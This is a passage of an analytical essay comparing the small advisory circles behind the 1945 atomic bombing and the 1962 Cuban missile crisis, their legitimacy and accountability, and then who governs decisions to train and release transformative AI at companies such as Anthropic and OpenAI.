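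Condorcet's other assumptions also fit the two cases badly. New members may be worse judges than the existing ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a group can then become less reliable as it grows. The theorem also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is choosing, which is easier to accept for "will Japan surrender after a demonstration?" than for "is it right to bomb a city?" Finally, the theorem is about voting, but neither president let his advisers vote on the outcome. Kennedy's advisers would have voted against the missile trade on 27 October.

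### What wider groups wanted in 1945

The best evidence about a wider group in 1945 comes from a July poll of scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Arthur Compton had suggested it, and the chemist Farrington Daniels ran it. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, told Compton that he had taken the questions in person to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups one at a time. Each voter put the number of his choice in an envelope. There were five options:

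| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in whatever way would best bring prompt surrender at the least cost in American forces' lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
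| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

It is unclear how far the result rejected the policy that Truman's officials were following. Only 15% chose the first option, which was closest to that policy, and 72% wanted some kind of demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use. But 61% chose one of the first two options, both of which allowed military use in Japan. The interpretation depends largely on what the largest group meant by a "military demonstration". The wording left open how many people a demonstration might kill, so some may have pictured an attack on a naval base, while others could have accepted an attack much like the one on Hiroshima, provided that Japan then had time to respond before the next bomb.

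The voting was private, which helped keep the answers independent, but the scientists had been arguing about the bomb for weeks. Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. The published copy of his memo dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. The vote was probably on Thursday the 12th, before the Trinity test, when nobody yet knew that the plutonium bomb would work.

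These scientists understood the weapon far better than most of the Interim Committee did. But they knew much less about the war, including what American codebreakers were reading in Tokyo's messages, and none of them would have had to explain a failed demonstration to the families of soldiers who died afterwards. Their vote therefore can't show that a demonstration would have worked, but it does show that most of a wider group who already knew the secret wanted to try something else first when offered the choice of not using the bomb on Japan. If they had belonged to the circle, its members would very probably have discussed the alternatives for longer than a lunch break.

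The American public, a much larger group, took the opposite view once it heard what had happened. In a poll that Gallup (2005) dates to 10–15 August 1945, 85% approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. *Fortune* magazine offered people more choices in a poll it published that November. Jackson (1946) reports in *The Quarter's Polls* that 53.5% thought the United States should have used the two bombs on cities just as it did. Another 22.7% wished it had quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender. Only 13.8% would have dropped the first on an unpopulated region, and 4.5% would have used none. In Canada, 77% thought the Allies should have used the bomb.

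Newspapers were even more united. According to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026), 1.7% of 595 editorials in 1945 opposed using the atomic bomb. But Americans did not support using every weapon. In a Gallup poll that August, half of respondents opposed using poison gas, even if it would have reduced American casualties.

Polls taken after the bombing don't show that the public, if consulted in July, would have chosen as Stimson and Groves did. Truman's government had just told people that Hiroshima was an army base, and they also knew that the war was ending. Gallup says that Japan's surrender probably raised approval, although if the dates of 10–15 August are right, some of the interviews came before the surrender. In the *Fortune* poll, 53% believed that Japan would have held out for at least six more months without the bomb. Historians still dispute that,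 and few people in 1945 had any way to check it, so the public had the same problem as a small group working from a shared briefing.

Approval of the bombings had fallen to 57% by 2005. In a more recent Pew survey reported by Mahoning Matters, 35% called them justified, 31% said they were not, and 33% were unsure. CISAC's *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* cautions against reading the decline as a moral rejection of nuclear weapons, since most Americans still support the attacks while wishing that officials had explored other strategies. A very large group can change its mind about a decision too late to help the people who had to make it.

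### What the generals and Congress wanted in 1962

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were a smaller group than Kennedy's advisers, but they could draw on the whole military staff. At their first meeting on 16 October, they disagreed. The army chief wanted a surprise air attack followed by an invasion, while the commandant of the Marine Corps preferred to give an ultimatum first. The air force's representative thought that air strikes and a blockade might make an invasion unnecessary, and General Taylor, the chairman, was not convinced that an invasion had to follow. Yet the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* show that they agreed at the same meeting to recommend surprise attacks on missiles, airfields, patrol boats and tanks, and to prepare for an invasion.

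The chiefs then kept recommending an attack for nearly two weeks. On 18 October, after seeing photographs of permanent launch sites, Taylor said he now thought that "occupation is the only answer", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 18*. LeMay asked, "Are we really going to do anything except talk?" On 27 October, LeMay and the navy's representative wanted the air strike by Monday the 29th unless there was proof the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. The army and Marine chiefs agreed. When Taylor presented the recommendation to the ExComm that afternoon, Robert Kennedy teased him by saying "Well, I'm surprised!", according to the National Security Archive.

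The Chiefs learned of Khrushchev's withdrawal from ticker tape at about 9.30 the next morning, while they were discussing whether to see the president. LeMay suspected that the Soviets would fake a withdrawal and still wanted to go to the White House. The others decided to wait for new photographs (the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 28*).

If Kennedy had given the Chiefs five votes, the case for attack would have been much stronger. But the votes would not have been independent, since the men shared a profession, a staff, the same intelligence and an assumption about the Soviet Union. On 17 October three officers who advised them concluded that Moscow would not start a general war over Cuba and would stop short of seizing Berlin, but McNamara and his deputy worried that the Soviets might attack the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The United States never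 attacked, so nobody knows which forecast was better. More generals would also not have corrected the Chiefs' belief about nuclear warheads. According to Time, the Chiefs recommended the strike on the 27th believing that none had arrived, although the army chief treated this as an open question the next morning.

The Chiefs also had a narrower job. McCone defended their advice as reasonable for people responsible for military success, but said civilians had to moderate it because civilians also had political responsibilities. The Chiefs' advice is therefore weak evidence of what they would have chosen if they had been responsible for the whole decision.

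Kennedy met the leaders of Congress at 5 p.m. on 22 October, two hours before he spoke on television. The Miller Center's *Meeting with the Congressional Leadership on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) lists thirteen senators and representatives. He told them he wanted to hear any strong disagreements. Richard Russell, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that "our responsibilities to our people demand some stronger steps than that", according to the transcript quoted by History News Network.

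McCone's notes, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*, record that Carl Vinson, a senior congressman, wanted any strike to use maximum force. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper thought that turning back Soviet ships would humiliate Moscow more than losing 5,000 men in Cuba. J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the blockade the worst option. He argued that if the Navy sank a Soviet ship, the United States would be at war with the Soviet Union, whereas an invasion would be an attack only on Cuba. Kennedy answered that an invasion would kill many Soviet soldiers, which he thought more provocative than stopping a ship. He admitted that nobody could be certain how Khrushchev would react.

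When the congressional leaders heard about the missiles on 22 October, they reacted much as the ExComm had on 16 October. Kennedy and most of his advisers had also wanted to attack at first, and it took them several days to change their minds. The congressional leaders had only about an hour and a half to respond, so their reaction doesn't show that a wider circle would have started a war.

McCone's conversations the next day support this reading. He talked separately to Russell, Hickenlooper and Vinson, and reported in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the file, October 23* that Russell had moved to "reserved approval" and Hickenlooper approved without reservation. Vinson approved of the speech but still thought military action would be needed, with 500,000 men instead of the planned 250,000. None of the three thought Kennedy should have launched a surprise attack. A night's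 reflection may have softened their views, but so may the pressure to support a president who had now committed himself publicly. McCone also reassured them that the speech left the way open for an attack, and Russell accepted the blockade only because he thought it would lead to one.

Four of the thirteen clearly pressed for stronger action. McCone recorded little about the opinions of several others, including Mike Mansfield and Hubert Humphrey, the Senate's Democratic leaders. After a week of argument, the group might have decided differently from what the loudest objections in that hurried meeting suggest.

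### What a small circle can do that a large one cannot

Kennedy's group had that week because so few people knew about the missiles. On 16 October the advisers discussed who else needed to know, and Taylor, in *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, suggested about ten people, mainly commanders. If the news had reached hundreds of officials and legislators, someone would probably have leaked it, and Kennedy would have had to respond in public while he still favoured an air strike.

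Privacy also made it easier for members to change their minds. Robert Kennedy argued for an invasion on Tuesday and against a surprise attack on Friday, and no newspaper accused him of weakness. The president's promise about the Jupiters also depended on privacy. These advantages came from secrecy as much as from the group's small size. A small group that meets in public has little more room to compromise than a parliament does, and meeting in private does not make members more candid if they fear their leader.

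The need for speed is a weaker argument for a small group than it first appears. Speed mattered on 27 October, when the ExComm had to answer a letter from Moscow the same day. But the Organization of American States, which represented governments across the hemisphere, also acted quickly. It endorsed the quarantine the day after the briefing, although many of the senators there had feared it would delay.

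There is also a statistical case for stopping at about a dozen members. *Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems* (2016), a Lund University study using simulated juries, found that a larger jury is in principle always better when a simple majority decides, but that the gain beyond 12 to 15 members is likely to be negligible. A government with twelve advisers would therefore probably gain little from adding twelve more of the same kind. The finding does not justify a circle whose members all depend on one source.

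Most of the advantages of a small circle did not apply in 1945. The Chicago scientists already knew about the bomb, so asking for their views risked no new leak, and Compton's poll shows that it could take a single afternoon. There was also enough time, since more than six weeks passed between the day Compton sent Stimson the Franck Report and the date of the strike order. Stimson could have added a few of the dissenters, or an expert on Japan, to the Interim Committee without making it unwieldy, and he would have heard different information and arguments.

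### Two cases with known endings

Everyone who compares these decisions knows that atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945 and that no city was destroyed in 1962. That makes it easy to see Kennedy's circle as careful and Truman's as careless, and to explain each outcome by how the group made its decision. If a Soviet captain had fired a nuclear torpedo on 27 October and started a war, historians would be searching the same transcripts for the mistakes that led to it, even though the advisers' reasoning would have been no worse.

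A single good outcome is weak evidence that a decision was made well. Suppose a good process would have avoided war 90% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time. If we start out thinking Kennedy was equally likely to have used either, learning that there was no war raises the probability that he used the good one only from 50% to 60%. The tapes and minutes are better evidence because they show what the advisers considered before they knew how the crisis would end.

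It is unclear how to judge the outcome in 1945. Burr lists questions that historians still dispute, including whether Japan would have surrendered after the Soviet declaration of war alone, whether a promise about the emperor would have ended the war sooner, and whether the bombing of Nagasaki was unnecessary. People's answers largely determine whether they see the Interim Committee's advice as a disaster, a grim necessity or something in between. We also can't know what would have happened if the Chicago scientists had been in charge.

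Two cases would be too few to show whether a larger group would have decided better, even if it were clear how well each small group did. The groups were similar in size, but the cases differ in almost every other way. One decision came at the end of a world war and the other in peacetime, and only in 1962 could the enemy respond with nuclear weapons. Both cases are also famous, and people rarely study small-circle decisions that drew little attention, whether they went well or badly. The Bay of Pigs landing is a useful third case because a small circle with several of the same members did much worse in 1961 than in 1962, so group size cannot explain the difference.

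## Whether so few people had the right to decide

A group can make a good decision that it had no right to make. A doctor who operates on a conscious patient without asking has done wrong, even if the operation succeeds. Likewise, the peaceful end of the missile crisis does not show that Kennedy was entitled to risk a nuclear war on everyone else's behalf. Conversely, someone who thinks the bombing of Hiroshima was a terrible mistake may still accept that Truman had the authority to order it.

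The right to decide can mean at least three things. Lawful authority means the constitution and statutes allowed this person to make this choice. Accountability means the public could find out afterwards what happened and remove or punish those responsible. The third and most demanding standard is that the people who would bear the consequences had some say beforehand, in person or through someone who spoke for them.

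### Lawful authority

Truman's legal position was the simpler one. Congress had declared war on Japan in December 1941, and the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* notes that it has not declared war on anyone since the Second World War. American law let a president in a declared war choose among the weapons he had. (Whether international law allowed the bombing of cities is a separate question.)

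Congress had also paid for the bomb, but hardly any of its members knew it. In 1944 officials asked for $800 million. Only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson. Congressional leaders put the money into a military spending bill under the words "expediting production". One senator got a telephone invitation an hour before the secret briefing, with instructions not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found no one who asked about the item.

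In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, warned Stimson that Congress was growing impatient about a project that employed 120,000 people and that nobody would explain. Patterson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that he had told a House subcommittee the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. He advised Stimson to show Engel what the project had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

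The War Department had also turned away a Senate committee, chaired by Harry Truman, that wanted to inspect the plutonium site in Washington State. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his questions, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. As a result, Truman, who would later authorise the use of the bomb, did not find out what it was while he was a senator.

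Members of Congress who voted for "expediting production" were not consenting to an atomic bomb. At most, Congress let its leaders keep a secret on its behalf, which is common enough in wartime. Aftergood (2014) lists hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress among the practices that the Manhattan Project pioneered or refined and that secret programmes continued to use after the war.

The United States was not in a declared war in 1962, and countries have traditionally treated a blockade as an act of war. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) argues that the framers of the Constitution gave Congress the decision to go to war and left the president the power to repel sudden attacks. An article in Just Security explains that the framers expected a deliberative body to be slower to fight than one person. It was not obvious that the missiles in Cuba counted as a sudden attack,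 since nobody had fired them.

On 3 October, Kennedy signed a joint resolution of Congress declaring that the United States was determined to prevent a foreign-backed military build-up in Cuba that endangered American security. Hulme (2023), in *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concludes that Congress had formally authorised what Kennedy did. Wilt (2019) disagrees, arguing that the resolution only expressed Congress's sentiments and that Kennedy acted on his own initiative. The wording favours Wilt, because it states what the country is determined to do without authorising the president to do it. But Kennedy cited the resolution in his proclamation of the quarantine, and Rusk later recalled that none of the congressional leaders at the White House on 22 October questioned the president's authority. Kennedy's legal case was respectable, though weaker than Truman's.

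The response to the missile crisis also became a precedent. In 1973 President Nixon vetoed the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without Congress's approval, and Congress overrode him. He had argued in his *Veto Message to the War Powers Resolution* (Teaching American History) that under such a law the United States might have been unable to respond as it had in 1962. This was not a strong example, because the law's main limit is sixty days and the quarantine lasted less than four weeks.

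### Accountability afterwards

Americans had elected Truman vice-president in 1944, when almost none of them knew about the bomb. In 1948 they could judge him for using it, and he won. By then they knew what the bomb had done to two cities, but the best-known account of the decision was Stimson's, which made the discussion look more thorough than it had been. Stimson and Groves, who had shaped the bombing more than Truman did, never had to face the voters.

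Kennedy's party faced voters on 6 November 1962, nine days after Khrushchev gave way, and kept control of both houses of Congress. Voters knew about the quarantine but not about the secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. An assassin killed Kennedy before he could stand for re-election. If the crisis had ended in a general nuclear war, there might have been no election where voters could hold anyone to account.

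Voters can also try to judge a candidate in advance. The 1964 campaign was partly about whether Barry Goldwater had the temperament to control nuclear weapons, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) compares it with the argument over Donald Trump in 2016. But van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, points out that nuclear deterrence makes such judgements unreliable. A candidate who wants to threaten a nuclear strike but would never order one has to sound like a candidate who would, so voters cannot know which policy they have agreed to.

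### A say for those affected

Britain was the one foreign government with a formal say in 1945, because the Quebec Agreement required its consent. On 4 July, Field Marshal Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the two countries' joint atomic work, that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. He added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with Truman at their coming meeting in Germany. The committee noted that the two governments had agreed. Bundy and Makins, who kept the minutes, recorded nothing under that item about which cities to bomb, how many bombs to use or whether to warn anyone.

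Britain consented as a partner in making the bomb, but the British public had no part in the decision. Britons voted in a general election the next day, and Clement Attlee had replaced Churchill as prime minister by the time the bomb fell on Hiroshima. C. D. Howe, a Canadian minister, was also at the meeting, but the agreement gave Canada no veto.

Nobody involved in the decision represented the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments do not ask enemy civilians for consent, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. The nearest practical substitute was a warning, which would have given the residents no say in the decision but would have given some of them a chance to leave. Marshall and Bard each suggested some kind of warning, but the Interim Committee recommended giving none.

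In 1962 Kennedy mostly informed his allies instead of consulting them. He sent Dean Acheson to Paris to brief President Charles de Gaulle on the day of his television speech. By Acheson's account, de Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform, and Acheson said to inform. The Organization of American States voted on the quarantine, but without Cuba, whose government its members had excluded that January.

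Kennedy treated Turkey worse. He secretly promised an exchange of missiles on the day Turkey's government rejected one, and his officials then misled both the Turks and the Italians about why he was removing their Jupiter missiles. Yet the exchange probably made people in Turkey safer, since the missiles would have been an early target in a war. Kennedy very likely decided well here, but he hid the decision from an ally whose territory he was bargaining over.

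Castro had agreed to take the Soviet missiles, but Khrushchev announced their removal on the radio without consulting him. Castro still obstructed the settlement by refusing to let inspectors into Cuba. Ordinary Cubans had even less influence. Nobody had asked them whether they wanted the missiles, and American planners expected an air strike to kill thousands of them.

Van Buuren argues that, by this standard, everyone whom nuclear weapons could harm ought to have a say in their use. Since that includes people all over the world, he concludes that no single country can govern the weapons democratically. The argument is consistent, but hardly any decision to fight a war could meet the same standard. It is more useful to ask how much of a say was practicable. A warning in 1945 was practicable, and so was an honest conversation with Turkey, at least after the crisis.

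### Dahl on guardianship

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, worried about this concentration of power for more than thirty years. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he wrote that secrecy had put decisions affecting vast numbers of people into very few hands. He acknowledged that this might be "no more than a passing adjustment to a novel situation", but very few people still held that power in 1985, when he published *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*.

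In the book, Dahl argues against guardianship, Plato's idea that a specially qualified minority should rule. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to serve the public instead of themselves. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, Dahl (1985) argued that the people who make nuclear policy cannot claim all three.

Many of the choices nuclear strategists make are moral ones, such as whom to target, whether to retaliate once deterrence has failed, and when it would be better to surrender. Dahl saw no reason to think that strategists were especially good at these questions, and suspected that their training might dull their moral sense. Their technical record was not reassuring either. American planners put several warheads on each missile despite critics' warnings that the Soviets would copy them. The Soviets did, and the Pentagon came to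 think both sides should go back to single warheads.

Dahl also used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people chose the first. When they described the same programmes in terms of deaths, most people chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl then imagined a choice between a strategy that makes nuclear war unlikely but would kill nearly all Americans if it failed, and one that makes war more likely but would kill only a quarter of them. No expert can work out the right answer, because it depends on which risk people are willing to bear.

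Dahl's argument challenges a possible defense of the existing system, that Americans have only delegated these decisions and can take them back. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* quotes his argument that people can delegate safely only if they know enough to set the terms. Otherwise they have given their authority away, and although elections continue, they live under a "de facto regime of guardianship".

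This describes 1945 well. The public could not set terms for a weapon it had not heard of, and the Target Committee treated the choice of a city as a technical problem. The Scientific Panel gave an opinion on a political and moral question even though it admitted to having no special competence in such questions. The description fits 1962 less well, since Kennedy had told the public in September roughly what would make him act.

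Dahl thought that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes, and that guardianship takes this chance away. He did not claim that ordinary people would always choose better. The chance to learn is a good reason to prefer democracy in general, but it is weakest for nuclear war, because one mistake might leave few people to learn from it.

### Scarry on consent to war

Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, blames the weapons more than the experts. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* she calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. She argues, according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), that the Constitution put two checks on war. Congress had to declare it, and then the population had to fight it. Soldiers can refuse to fight. Scarry's example is Churchill,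 who wanted to send British troops against the Bolsheviks after the First World War but complained that the soldiers would not let him. A president with nuclear weapons needs neither Congress nor an army. Scarry says Americans had to choose between the weapons and these checks, and "we got rid of Congress and the citizens."

The missile crisis partly supports her argument. An invasion of Cuba would have needed more than 100,000 men to go ashore, while a nuclear strike would have needed far fewer people to act. The Manhattan Project is harder to reconcile with her argument, because it took half a million people to make the first bombs. They might have been able to hold the project back by refusing to work, but secrecy kept many of them from knowing what they were making, so they could not give or withhold consent even before the bomb existed.

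The record of ordinary war also counts against Scarry's argument. The fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 required thousands of airmen and was part of a war that Congress had declared, yet they burned the city. Scarry observes that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the atomic bomb. But the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration and without using nuclear weapons, so the bomb cannot fully explain Congress's decline. Congress also does not always hold a president back. Hulme (2021), in *Congress, the Cuba Resolution and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, finds that the mood in Congress strongly influenced both sides in 1962, and several congressional leaders wanted Kennedy to do more than blockade Cuba.

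### Delegation, emergency and refusal

Defenders of presidential control usually begin with the fact that voters elect the president. This argument supports Kennedy better than Truman, who had inherited the office from Roosevelt, but it supports neither of them on matters that they or their officials hid from voters.

They also argue that an emergency leaves no time to consult anyone. This would be hard to rebut if enemy missiles were minutes from landing, but van Buuren notes that only retaliation is so urgent. In 1985 American officials estimated that they would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Neither Truman in 1945 nor Kennedy in the first week of the crisis had to decide in minutes. Kennedy had a better excuse for not asking Congress, which was that a vote would have revealed to Khrushchev what Kennedy knew.

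The most interesting defence is that one accountable person can refuse to use the bomb. Truman had this in mind when he halted the atomic bombing on 10 August 1945 and kept the decision to himself from then on. Wellerstein, quoted by Lauder, describes Truman's tightening control as "something like atonement" for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The worry then was that generals would be too ready to use the weapon. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, thinks this worry was probably right until at least the 1960s, and Kennedy's dealings with the Joint Chiefs are consistent with that view.

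Truman's reason justifies letting a civilian refuse a strike, but not letting one civilian approve it alone. Wellerstein points out that the law could require two civilians to agree, which would still let either refuse. Suppose each would wrongly approve a strike one time in ten and rightly approve a necessary one nine times in ten. If their judgments were independent, both would approve a wrong strike only one time in a hundred, but they would both approve a necessary one only 81% of the time. Officials who share the same briefing would not be so independent. An enemy might also try to kill one of them. Wellerstein suggests that authority could revert to one person in circumstances fixed beforehand.

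American policy instead lets the president alone order a nuclear strike, although Wellerstein finds no statute that names who may do so. The Defense Department stated in 2013 that the president has "the sole authority" to order one, according to Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*.

That rule came under heavy criticism in 2026. On 28 February President Trump ordered an attack on Iran without Congress's approval, and many Democrats called it illegal (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*). On 7 April he threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not give way. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) thought his administration was alluding to nuclear weapons and called on Congress to intervene. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that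 he has many of the psychological traits that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. By November more than 200 organisations had asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*).

Much of this criticism is about one man, and his supporters can answer that voters knew his temperament when they chose him. Scarry's objection does not depend on who is president. In The Nation's *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill*, she calls the arrangement catastrophic "even in the hands of the best of men". Wellerstein also distrusts the scenario of a mad president whom officers would obviously disobey. He is more concerned that the president, whom Truman meant to be the safeguard, could make a bad decision in a real crisis, and that officers might think it unwise but still feel bound to carry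 it out.

Kennette Benedict, a former publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2017. It would have required the president to get Congress's permission for any nuclear strike except in retaliation for a nuclear attack. Congress did not pass it. Such a law would have left Kennedy free to order the quarantine. Nobody had asked Truman whether to use the bomb in 1945, but under such a law he would have had to put that question to Congress.

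## Who would make the first decisions over transformative AI

Under American policy, only the president can order a nuclear strike. No comparable rule specifies who may build or deploy transformative AI. Private companies are developing it, and as of late 2026 their executives make most of the decisions, within limits the companies largely set themselves.

There will probably be a series of decisions rather than a single one. A company has to decide whether to train a more capable model, whether to use it internally, whether to let it do AI research, whether to release it, and whether to supply it to a government. It also has to decide what values to train into the model and whose instructions the model should follow. Different people can make these decisions months apart, and outsiders hear least about the early ones.

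### From training to release

AI companies in the United States do not need outside approval for a training run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closest to binding itself when its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The commitment had been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let the company lower its protections if competitors did not match them. In a later revision, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which leaves the choice with its leaders.

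A company can use a model internally long before the public sees it. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, but the reports cover internal models only when the company judges that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund still count this as progress, because no other leading developer explains in a structured way why it went ahead.

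Engineers can hand AI research over to AI gradually, starting with small tasks and moving to larger ones, without anyone making a single formal decision. Anthropic's policy used to require the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had good reasons to rewrite a rule that was hard to apply. But according to Williams and Freund, it had also acknowledged that burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The people who interpret the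 tests therefore have considerable power over what happens next.

The decision to release a model is the most formal of these. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee made the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept. An internal safety group made recommendations, and the board could reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy in 2025 similarly relied on its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger the company adds to what its competitors are creating anyway. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability, which would be a new commitment.

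The Trust began with five trustees, whom Anthropic tried to insulate from any financial interest in the company. In April 2026, Anthropic widened the Trust's role. The trustees can now ask for an outside review of a risk report, approve the choice of reviewer and expect regular briefings. If they dislike a release that does not need their approval, their main recourse is their say over who sits on the board.

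At every company, whoever chooses the directors can in principle overrule the chief executive, and at some of them it is the same person.

| Company | Who has the most say over the board |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to elect a majority of directors |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, who together hold most of the votes in its parent, Alphabet |
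| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and holder of most of the votes |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive and controlling shareholder |

### Governments as customers, and whose values

Governments and AI companies can each refuse to do business with the other. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The previous winter, Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*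 (2026) contrasts this treatment with the administration's professed dislike of regulation. The dispute shows that a company can refuse even a very powerful customer, though the department penalised Anthropic for refusing and could still buy from other companies.

Very few people choose a model's values. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, describing the character and priorities it wants the model to have. Under one provision, Claude should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, but Anthropic's staff wrote that provision and can rewrite it. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In 2025 it asked about a thousand people in various countries how its models should behave, then chose some of their preferences to adopt. Publishing these documents lets outsiders compare what a model does with what its makers intended, but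 it would not reveal a loyalty that someone had secretly trained into the model.

### When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They clearly had the authority to dismiss him, because a nonprofit controlled the business, its directors answered to a mission instead of shareholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

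Altman was back five days later. Microsoft had offered to hire him along with any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new directors, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

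The four directors had the formal power to make the decision, but it turned out that they also needed the consent of people who had no formal power. This is only one case, and the directors handled it badly. They gave the staff and Microsoft almost no explanation and had no successor ready whom the staff would accept. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept more people on its side. The employees showed that they could block a decision about who ran the company, but they used that power to rescue a chief executive, so this is weak evidence of whether they would use it to restrain one.

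OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The OpenAI Foundation can now appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. State officials therefore influenced who can block the company's decisions. But a committee that stopped a valuable release would face much the same pressure from staff and investors as the directors did in 2023.

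### The accord and the task force

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

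Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of control. First, it should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should then check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

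None of these layers lets anyone outside a company forbid a training run or a release. The auditor comes closest to being independent, but the company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's own directors. At Meta, those directors would be supervising a man with enough votes to replace them. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi 2026), Scott Kupor, one of the officials responsible for the policy, and other officials argue that audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival ordinary government oversight. They have a point, since directors who ignore a written warning may have to answer to shareholders in court. But securities law protects investors, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares in the company that made it.

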